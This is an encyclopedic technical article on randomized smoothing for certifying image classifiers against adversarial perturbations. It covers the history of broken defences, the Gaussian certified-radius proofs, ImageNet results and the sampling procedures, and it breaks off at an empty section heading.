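# Randomized smoothing: certifying classifiers by averaging their predictions under noise

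## Before 2019: broken defences and proofs that did not scale

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique that makes a classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input and proves how much change it can withstand. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on them and returns the label with the most votes. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the change to the input that provably cannot alter the result. Researchers developed the method in 2018 and 2019, when most other defences had failed under attack and the few that came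 with proofs worked only on small networks.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Most experiments use three public datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so an input has 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is much harder. Its photographs fall into 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize them to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

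Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to a wrong class they had chosen. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Many also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one trained network.

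Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the network's error, which shows whether raising or lowering each input number increases the error, and moved every number by 0.007 in the direction that increases it. On GoogLeNet's scale, that is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They attributed this to many tiny changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn, and n is very large for a photograph.

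Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones, because their effects mostly cancel. In one MNIST test by Szegedy and colleagues, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Randomized smoothing uses a classifier's tolerance of large random noise to protect it against small adversarial changes.

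### Threat models and norms

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the adversary may do. In the usual "white-box" model, the adversary knows the network, its weights and the defence, and may change the input by a limited amount. Researchers measure this amount with an ℓp norm. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers change, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. The inputs within the allowed distance of the original form a ball around it, and the adversary may pick any point in the ball.

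With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 is small but not negligible. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), it is enough to alter one pixel by 255 levels, the full range from black to white, or ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. (The last figure follows from √1000 × 8/255 ≈ 0.99.) The choice of norm matters a good deal, since changing every number in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by one level gives an ℓ∞ change of only 1/255 but an ℓ2 change of about 1.5.

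Norm balls leave out many changes that don't affect what an image shows. Rotating a photograph of a panda by a few degrees can move it a long way in ℓ2 distance, but it still shows a panda. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) lists a better description of the changes a network ought to withstand among the major challenges ahead. Norm balls have stayed the standard, probably because they are simple enough to prove theorems about.

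### Why empirical defences lost trust

The only evidence for an empirical defence is that known attacks fail against it. Such defences had a poor record up to 2018. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

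Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the detectors they examined. One of them, a network with an extra output class for adversarial inputs, caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the defended network, they succeeded 100% of the time, and the average ℓ2 change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

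*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the most damaging survey, came a few months later. It examined the nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as white-box secure but without a proof. Seven of them appeared strong because they made the gradient useless, which stops attacks that follow the gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues got around this with fairly simple changes to the attack. If a defence first cleaned the image with a step that had no usable gradient, they ran the step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. If a defence relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and four of the defences were left with 9% accuracy or less on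 CIFAR-10. Adding randomness to a classifier therefore does not protect it by itself.

Adversarial training was the one approach that held up. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it on MNIST to cut a network's error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later built a stronger version, which searches the whole ball by repeated gradient steps. It still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031. But that figure reflects only the attacks they tried. A better attack could lower it, and no number of failed attacks can rule that out.

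In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) described an arms race that the attackers were winning, and said that many of the ICLR defences had been broken before the conference finished reviewing them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show most papers that propose defences to be incorrect. The case against empirical defences was therefore that nobody could tell in advance which ones would fail.

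### What a certified defence promises

Along with its prediction, a certified defence supplies a proof that no change to the input within a stated set, usually a norm ball, alters the predicted label. The radius of that ball is called the certified radius. The proof covers attacks within the set that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network. The label can still be wrong, since a classifier can make the same mistake at an input and everywhere nearby.

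Researchers therefore score a certified defence by its certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and 50 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%, and no attack smaller than 0.5 can reduce its accuracy on those 100 images below that. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest known attack.

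### How the early verifiers worked

Before 2019, proofs of robustness came from analysing the network itself. Most of these networks consist of layers that take weighted sums and then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The analysis is hard because the inputs to some ReLUs can change sign within the ball. If none did, the network would be linear there and easy to analyse.

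Exact verifiers consider the switches case by case, and a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Its solver postpones splitting the problem into cases and often avoids it, which allowed it to verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the solver to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs by first computing the range of values that each ReLU can receive. In a small ball many ReLUs never switch, and only the rest need a yes-or-no variable in the optimization problem. For one MNIST classifier and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1,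 the method found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others.

Conservative verifiers give up that precision for speed. At each layer of the network, they compute a set that contains every value the adversary could produce. Wong and Kolter replace the graph of each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a triangle that encloses it, so the final set has flat sides and is easy to search. If no point in this oversized set changes the label, then no point in the true set does. Otherwise, the verifier can't certify the input, though it may still be safe. To keep the sets tight, Wong and Kolter trained the network against the worst point in them, which produced an MNIST classifier whose error provably stays under 5.8% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1.

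Another option is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the top score leads the runner-up by m and no score can change faster than L, then no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the label. The quick way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the separate layers, but the product tends to be far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the constant of the whole network is much smaller. Wong and Kolter found that these layerwise bounds were typically worse than their own by many orders of magnitude.

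### Why none of them reached ImageNet

One obstacle was computation time, which for Wong and Kolter's method grew, in the worst case, with the square of the number of units in the network. Wong and colleagues reduced this to linear growth during training by estimating the bounds with random projections. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 hidden units, more than ten times the size of earlier certified networks. A chain of such networks, each taking the inputs the previous ones could not certify, lowered the certified error for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 from the previous best of 80% to 36.4%.

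That was real progress, but the chain misclassified 35.9% of CIFAR-10 images with no adversary present, while ordinary networks misclassified about 5%. At 8/255, the size of change that most empirical work considered, the best certified error was 71%. The training penalizes anything that loosens the bounds, and Wong and colleagues observed that it typically drove many of the network's weights to exactly zero, which left much of the network unused. Their experiments stopped at CIFAR-10, and they acknowledged in a footnote that this was ironic for a paper with "scaling" in its title.

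ImageNet has about 49 times as many numbers per input as CIFAR-10 and needs deeper networks, in which looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 units, and reached that size only when training had limited what the network could express. Conservative methods scaled further but had not been feasible on any network that performed well on ImageNet, and they needed a particular architecture or a lot of custom work for each new one. In 2018, proofs that relied on a network's internals were limited to small networks, though deterministic verifiers have improved since.

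### Voting under noise, before the proofs

Randomized smoothing needs only the base classifier's predictions on noisy inputs, so it does not have to analyse the classifier's internal workings. The noise usually follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each number in the input receives an independent draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The total noise is large compared with adversarial changes. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, its typical ℓ2 length is about 28.

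The rest of the subject uses Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a threshold. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, because about nine draws in ten fall below 1.28. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows slowly but without limit as p approaches 1. The smoothing certificate uses Φ⁻¹ to convert a share of the vote into a distance.

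Researchers proposed voting under noise as a defence before anyone proved a certificate for it. Cohen and colleagues credit Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong, in 2017, and Xuanqing Liu and colleagues, in 2018, with similar techniques. Both groups offered them as heuristic defences, and neither proved that the vote would stay the same within any given distance of the input.

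## 2018 to 2019: the Gaussian certificate and its proof

Between February 2018 and February 2019, three groups proved that a vote under Gaussian noise cannot change within a computable distance of the input. All three proofs compare noisy copies of the input x with noisy copies of x + v, where v is the adversary's change. The noise is so much larger than v that these two clouds of points overlap heavily. If the base classifier f labels nearly all of the first cloud "panda", it must also label much of the second cloud "panda", regardless of f's internal structure. The proofs measure the overlap differently, and each measure gave a larger certified radius than the one before.

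### PixelDP and differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took their measure from the theory of privacy. Differential privacy is a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing any one person's record. The owner of the database adds random noise to each answer, enough that changing one record would hardly change the probability of any answer. Formally, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

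P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible answers and every two databases d and d′ that differ in one record. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, for instance, an answer that has probability 0.5 on one database has probability at most about 0.554 on the other.

In their defence, PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database, its pixels as the records, and the noisy classifier as the procedure that answers queries. Instead of databases that differ in one record, they considered images within a distance L of each other. For ℓ2 distance, they used a known result that Gaussian noise with σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε makes the procedure (ε, δ)-private for any ε up to 1. Later processing of the noisy image can't undo this privacy, so any kind of network can be used to classify it.

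The certificate takes two more lines. Let p_A be the top class's average score under noise and p_B the runner-up's. (PixelDP averages the network's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, but the argument works equally well for shares of a vote.) By the privacy inequality, the adversary cannot push the top class's average below (p_A − δ)/e^ε or lift the runner-up's above e^ε p_B + δ. The top class therefore stays on top if

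p_A > e^{2ε} p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

A score is always between 0 and 1, so a rare large change moves the average by at most δ, and the condition already allows for that. This means δ is not a chance of failure here, though people in privacy work often read it as the chance that the protection fails.

This was enough to produce the first certificates on ImageNet. To avoid retraining a large network from scratch, Lecuyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder (a small network that learns to reproduce its input) with noise after its first layer. They placed it in front of Google's existing Inception-v3 network and briefly trained the two together. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.09. A noisier version had an accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 40% for changes of up to 0.2. These radii are small. Altering a single colour value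 in the image by 51, on a scale of 0 to 255, is already a change of 0.2.

### A tighter bound from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, measured the overlap with Rényi divergence instead. It compares two distributions P and Q by averaging a power of their ratio:

D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^a], for an order a > 1.

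The divergence is 0 when P and Q are the same and grows as they separate. Moving a Gaussian by a distance r produces a divergence of exactly ar²/(2σ²). Applying f to samples from both Gaussians cannot increase the divergence, because processing samples never makes their distributions easier to tell apart. So the distribution of labels at x + v diverges from the one at x by at most ar²/(2σ²).

Li and colleagues then worked out how far a distribution of labels has to move before a different class wins. The cheapest way to overturn the vote is to bring the top two classes level, and this takes a divergence of at least

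−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^{1−a} + p_B^{1−a}))^{1/(1−a)}.

If ar²/(2σ²) is smaller than this for some order a, a change of length r cannot alter the label. The certified radius is the largest r that meets this condition for some a.

In their simulations, the new radius was always larger than PixelDP's, and more than twice as large when p_A and p_B were far apart, which they described as the most common case in practice. On MNIST with σ = 0.7, they guaranteed at least 51% accuracy under any attack with ℓ2 norm below 1.4. Certified accuracy was still clearly lower than accuracy under real attacks, and they wrote that either the bound was loose, as it turned out to be, or the attacks were too weak.

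### The tight radius

Cohen and colleagues looked for the exact answer. Suppose one knows how often f returns each of its top two classes on noisy copies of x, and nothing else about f. How far can the input move before another class could win? Let p_A be the top-class probability, meaning the probability that f returns its most frequent class on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at every point closer to x in ℓ2 distance than

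R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem requires no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size or design and can even be random. It also holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. This matters in practice because nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they have to be estimated from samples. Because the analysis no longer involved privacy, Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP and called the method randomized smoothing.

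The runner-up can have at most the share that the top class leaves over, so p_B = 1 − p_A is always a safe choice. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Take σ = 0.5. If f returns the top class on 80% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. At 99% it is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and at 99.9% it is 0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55. Putting the same numbers into all three formulas gives:

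| p_A (σ = 0.5, p_B = 1 − p_A) | PixelDP | Rényi bound | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

PixelDP's radius hardly grows once p_A exceeds 0.99. Its formula for Gaussian noise is valid only for ε up to 1, which caps the radius at about 0.57σ however large p_A is. The tight radius goes to infinity as p_A approaches 1. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach any point, so f can return one class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

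Li and colleagues later acknowledged that the new radius improved on theirs. They objected that its proof requires noise with the same spread in every direction, which makes it hard to extend to other norms.

### The proof for two classes

Suppose that A and B are the only classes, and fix a change v of length r. Let S be the set of points that f labels A. A noisy copy of x lands in S with probability p_A, and the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + v if a noisy copy of x + v lands in S with probability above ½. The shape of S is unknown, and for a real network it is too complicated to work out. The proof therefore considers every set that has probability p_A under the noise around x, and finds the one with the smallest probability under the noise around x + v.

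At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

exp((v·(z − x))/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).

Here the dot product v·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of v. Nothing else about z affects the ratio. The ratio is low for points on the side of x away from the adversary's change and high for points on the side toward it.

The worst set must hold a share p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. Taking the points with the lowest ratio first, and stopping once their share of the first cloud reaches p_A, gives a half-space H, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. No other set with the same share of the first cloud holds less of the second. To see why, suppose S is such a set. Then the part of S outside H and the part of H outside S hold equal shares of the first cloud. Every point outside H has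 a higher ratio than every point inside, so the part of S outside H holds at least as much of the second cloud as the part of H outside S. Therefore S holds at least as much of the second cloud as H does.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. The adversary's problem has the same form, because a classifier that changes its vote between x and x + v is in effect distinguishing the noise distributions around those two points. The lemma limits how well any classifier can do that.

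What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of v, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For H to catch a share p_A of the first cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x on the side towards x + v. Moving the centre to x + v brings it closer to the boundary by r, so H catches a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

of the second cloud. This is above ½ exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since f does at least as well as this worst case, g still returns A.

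With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, for example, the top class's share stays at or above Φ(2.33 − 1) ≈ 0.91 after a change of length 0.5. A change of length 1 can lower it to Φ(0.33) ≈ 0.63, and the guarantee ends at length 1.16.

With more than two classes, the worst case has a second half-space for the runner-up, on the opposite side of x. The runner-up's share grows from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting this equal to the top class's share and solving for r gives the general formula, with its factor of ½.

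The proof assumes that σ is the same at x and x + v. The formula therefore doesn't directly apply when a defender chooses σ separately for each input, because the adversary's perturbation might also change σ.

### A second proof, through a Lipschitz constant

A more general result, published a few months later, gives the same radius with a shorter proof. It appears in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019). If h is any function with values between 0 and 1, and ĥ(x) is its average over Gaussian noise around x, then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

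One proof of this uses Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian averages that Salman and colleagues also use to write down the gradient of a smoothed score. By this identity, the slope of ĥ in any direction is 1/σ times the average of Z·h, where Z is the noise in that direction divided by σ. If the average of h is p, the average of Z·h is largest when h equals 1 on the share p of the noise with the largest Z and 0 elsewhere, which is the half-space again. This largest value is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, so the slope of ĥ is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the product of these two slopes, so it is at most 1/σ.

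To derive the certificate, let h be 1 where f returns a given class and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is that class's share of the vote. The older Lipschitz radius is m/(2L), where m is the lead and L is the Lipschitz constant. Substituting m = Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and L = 1/σ gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Smoothing gives a small L without analyzing the classifier's layers.

Much of the radius comes from the conversion through Φ⁻¹. A vote share of 0.5 can change by as much as 0.40/σ per unit of distance, but a share of 0.99 can change by only 0.027/σ, so a lopsided vote changes slowly at first. Using the constant 0.40/σ everywhere would certify a radius of only 0.61 for σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, about half of the true 1.16.

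Researchers still use both views. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the Neyman–Pearson argument as the standard way to derive a certificate, with the Lipschitz property as an alternative. In their own problem, the noise affects a whole training set and the ratio of densities is too complicated to work with, so they bound divergences instead, much as Li and colleagues did. They also cite 2026 work that connects the Neyman–Pearson view with differential privacy. PixelDP's small radii therefore seem to come from the particular inequalities it used, not from the idea of treating robustness as privacy.

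### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight because proving a larger one would require more information about f than p_A and p_B. For any change v longer than R, some base classifier, such as the half-space from the proof, has exactly these probabilities at x, yet its top class there loses the vote at x + v. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the argument holds whichever way v points, and the changes that one can certify from p_A and p_B form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

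For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact in a stronger sense, because the certified radius equals the true distance from x to the decision boundary for any σ. Such a classifier divides the space with one flat boundary, and most noisy copies of x fall on x's side of it, so smoothing changes none of its predictions. If x is at a distance D from the boundary, then p_A = Φ(D/σ), and the formula gives R = σ · D/σ = D.

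A particular network can be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case with one input number and σ = 1. The base classifier returns B on a short interval around zero and A everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, noise around zero lands outside it 54% of the time, so g returns A there by a narrow margin and the certified radius is 0.1. Moving the input away from zero in either direction makes A more likely, so g returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The certified radius is still 0.1 because it is calculated from the 54% alone, and if the base classifier instead returned A on a half-space with that same probability, g would stop returning A just beyond 0.1.

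Neural networks fall somewhere between these two cases. To find out where, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial example beyond R, using 20 gradient steps and 1,000 noisy copies per step. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. So for about half of the images, the certified radius was at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

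The real share is probably higher. The attack looked for changes that raise the base classifier's average error on noisy copies, which is not quite the same as overturning the vote, and Cohen and colleagues admitted that this was the wrong objective. Salman and colleagues, who designed an attack on the smoothed scores, considered the difference crucial in practice. The images on which the 2019 attack failed may be robust at 2R, or the attack may have missed changes that would overturn the vote.

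### ImageNet in 2019, and the price of noise

Cohen and colleagues tested the certificate on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. They trained one network on noisy images for each of three noise levels. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent. At radius 0, this is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier with no adversary.

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
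|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best results were 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. (The paper's summary gives σ = 0.5 for the 19%, but its full results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.) Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. PixelDP had reached 40% at radius 0.2 a year earlier, though with a different network. Later methods have improved on all of these numbers.

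The sudden drops to zero come from sampling. With the 100,000 noisy copies that Cohen and colleagues used for each image, no certificate can exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label.

The rest of the table reflects a trade-off in the choice of σ. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same share of the vote certifies a larger radius when σ is larger. To certify a radius of 0.5, the top class needs 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25, but only 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. However, noisier images are harder to recognize. The correct class loses the vote on more of them, and accuracy without an adversary drops from 67% to 57% and then 44%. At radius 0.5, the lower threshold does not make up for this loss, and σ = 0.25 does best. At radius 1.0, σ = 0.25 would require 99.997% of the vote, which is more than the sampling can confirm, so σ = 0.5 does best.

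CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. Accuracy without an adversary was 83% at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. The best certified accuracy was 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0. Anyone deploying a smoothed classifier has to choose σ beforehand, and so decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection against larger changes.

The formula contains no term for the number of pixels. This may look like a weakness, because a fixed ℓ2 radius covers smaller visible changes in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues replied that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose a classifier first averages each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise draws halves the standard deviation, so an image with twice the height and width can take twice the σ for the same p_A, and its certified radius doubles. This is a fair answer, but enlarging the image also doubles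 the ℓ2 length of any visible change to it, so the doubled radius protects against much the same visible changes as before.

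## Since 2019: estimating the certificate by sampling, and its cost

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) requires p_A, the probability that the base classifier f returns the top class when noise is added to x. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. For a linear classifier, the region where f returns the top class is a half-space, so one evaluation of Φ gives p_A. A deep network's region has an enormous number of flat pieces in a space of up to 150,528 dimensions. A grid with two points per coordinate would need 2^150,528 runs of the network for one ImageNet photograph.

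Sampling works because its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If f returns a class on a share p of all noisy copies, its share among n random copies typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 10,000, that is 0.003. But there is a small chance α that a misleading sample makes the certificate false.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues supplied two sampling procedures, which most later work has used or adapted. PREDICT only classifies:

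1. Run f on n noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of these n_A + n_B votes were a fair coin toss.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

With α = 0.001 and 100 votes shared between two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class if the split is at least 67 to 33 and abstains otherwise. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction g(x) is at most α.

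CERTIFY also returns a radius:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies (100 in the 2019 experiments) and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies (100,000 in those experiments) and count the votes for that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_low on the class's probability that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If p_low is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

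CERTIFY draws separate samples in step 1 because the bound in step 3 is valid for a class chosen before the count. Suppose f splits its votes evenly between two classes. If CERTIFY picked the winner and estimated its share from the same votes, either class could by chance receive enough votes to be certified, and the probability of a false certificate could be as high as 2α.

A wrong guess in step 1 wastes the samples but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Any class other than the top class has a probability of at most ½, so its p_low can exceed ½ only if the bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most α. If the bound is right and above ½, the class must be the top class, and the radius is no larger than the true σΦ⁻¹(p_A). So with probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a true certificate. This holds for each input separately, whatever the input is, provided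 the noise generator works properly.

### How far a given number of samples can reach

The lower bound in step 3 is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. After k votes out of n, it is the smallest probability p at which k or more votes would still have a chance above α. When all n votes agree, that chance is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). Even a unanimous vote therefore leaves p_low below 1, and no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, the certified radii are:

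| Samples n | 99% of votes agree | All votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |

If p_A is exactly 0.99, the true radius is 2.33σ, and 1,000 samples already certify 85% of it. Extra samples help more when the vote is unanimous, but still not by much. Ten times as many samples make the gap between p_low and 1 ten times smaller, which Φ⁻¹ converts into less than 1σ of extra radius, and each further tenfold increase adds less. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all with the same label.

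This ceiling causes the sudden drop at the end of published accuracy curves. For the 2019 ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, the ceiling is a radius of 1.90. Images whose noisy copies nearly all get the same label are certified at radii just below 1.90, even if their true radii are much larger. The position of the drop therefore depends on the number of samples much more than on the classifier.

The choice of α matters much less. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million only brings the ceiling for 100,000 samples down from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

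Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that part of the drop comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound itself. If the true p_A is above α^(1/n), the bound is never too high, although it only has to be right 99.9% of the time. Voráček removes this excess caution by including a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, in the calculation. For a unanimous vote, the bound rises from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n). The gain is small (with W = ½ and 100,000 samples, the radius goes from 3.81σ to 3.84σ), but Voráček proves that no other valid bound is tighter, so any further savings have to come from drawing fewer samples.

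### Computing time and abstention

On a single RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Their 2019 paper certified 500 ImageNet images, which took about 15 hours per noise level. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

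Sampling still takes a lot of compute despite faster hardware, because base classifiers have grown too. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) smooths a large language model that labels network traffic. Every noisy copy requires a call to the model, so Li draws only 200 per input, which caps the certified radius at 1.83σ. At σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.46 and the median certified radius was about 0.45, so at least half of the certificates were at or near the cap.

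Prediction without a radius takes far less computation. With 100 samples, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and was right 65% of the time at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Abstention also depends on how well the base classifier performs under the noise. On one of Li's datasets, the smoothed model abstained on up to 68% of inputs when the noise covered every feature, and on 8% when it covered only the features an attacker controls. Li attributes this mainly to the model having been trained only on the second kind of noise.

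These rates are for ordinary inputs. An adversary can make PREDICT abstain much more often without leaving the certified radius. Within that radius, the top class is guaranteed more than half of the vote, so the smoothed classifier's answer can't change, but PREDICT abstains unless the top class has a clear lead in the sampled votes. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, for example, the certified radius is 1.16. A change of length 1.1 can lower the top class's share to 55%, and with 100 samples PREDICT would then abstain about 99% of the time.

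Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a margin. By the formula for the worst-case share, the top class's share of the vote stays above q at every distance up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the same example, the top class keeps at least 75% of the vote up to a distance of 0.83, and PREDICT answers about 97% of the time there. The smaller radius is probably the better choice when availability matters as well as correctness.

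### Drawing fewer samples

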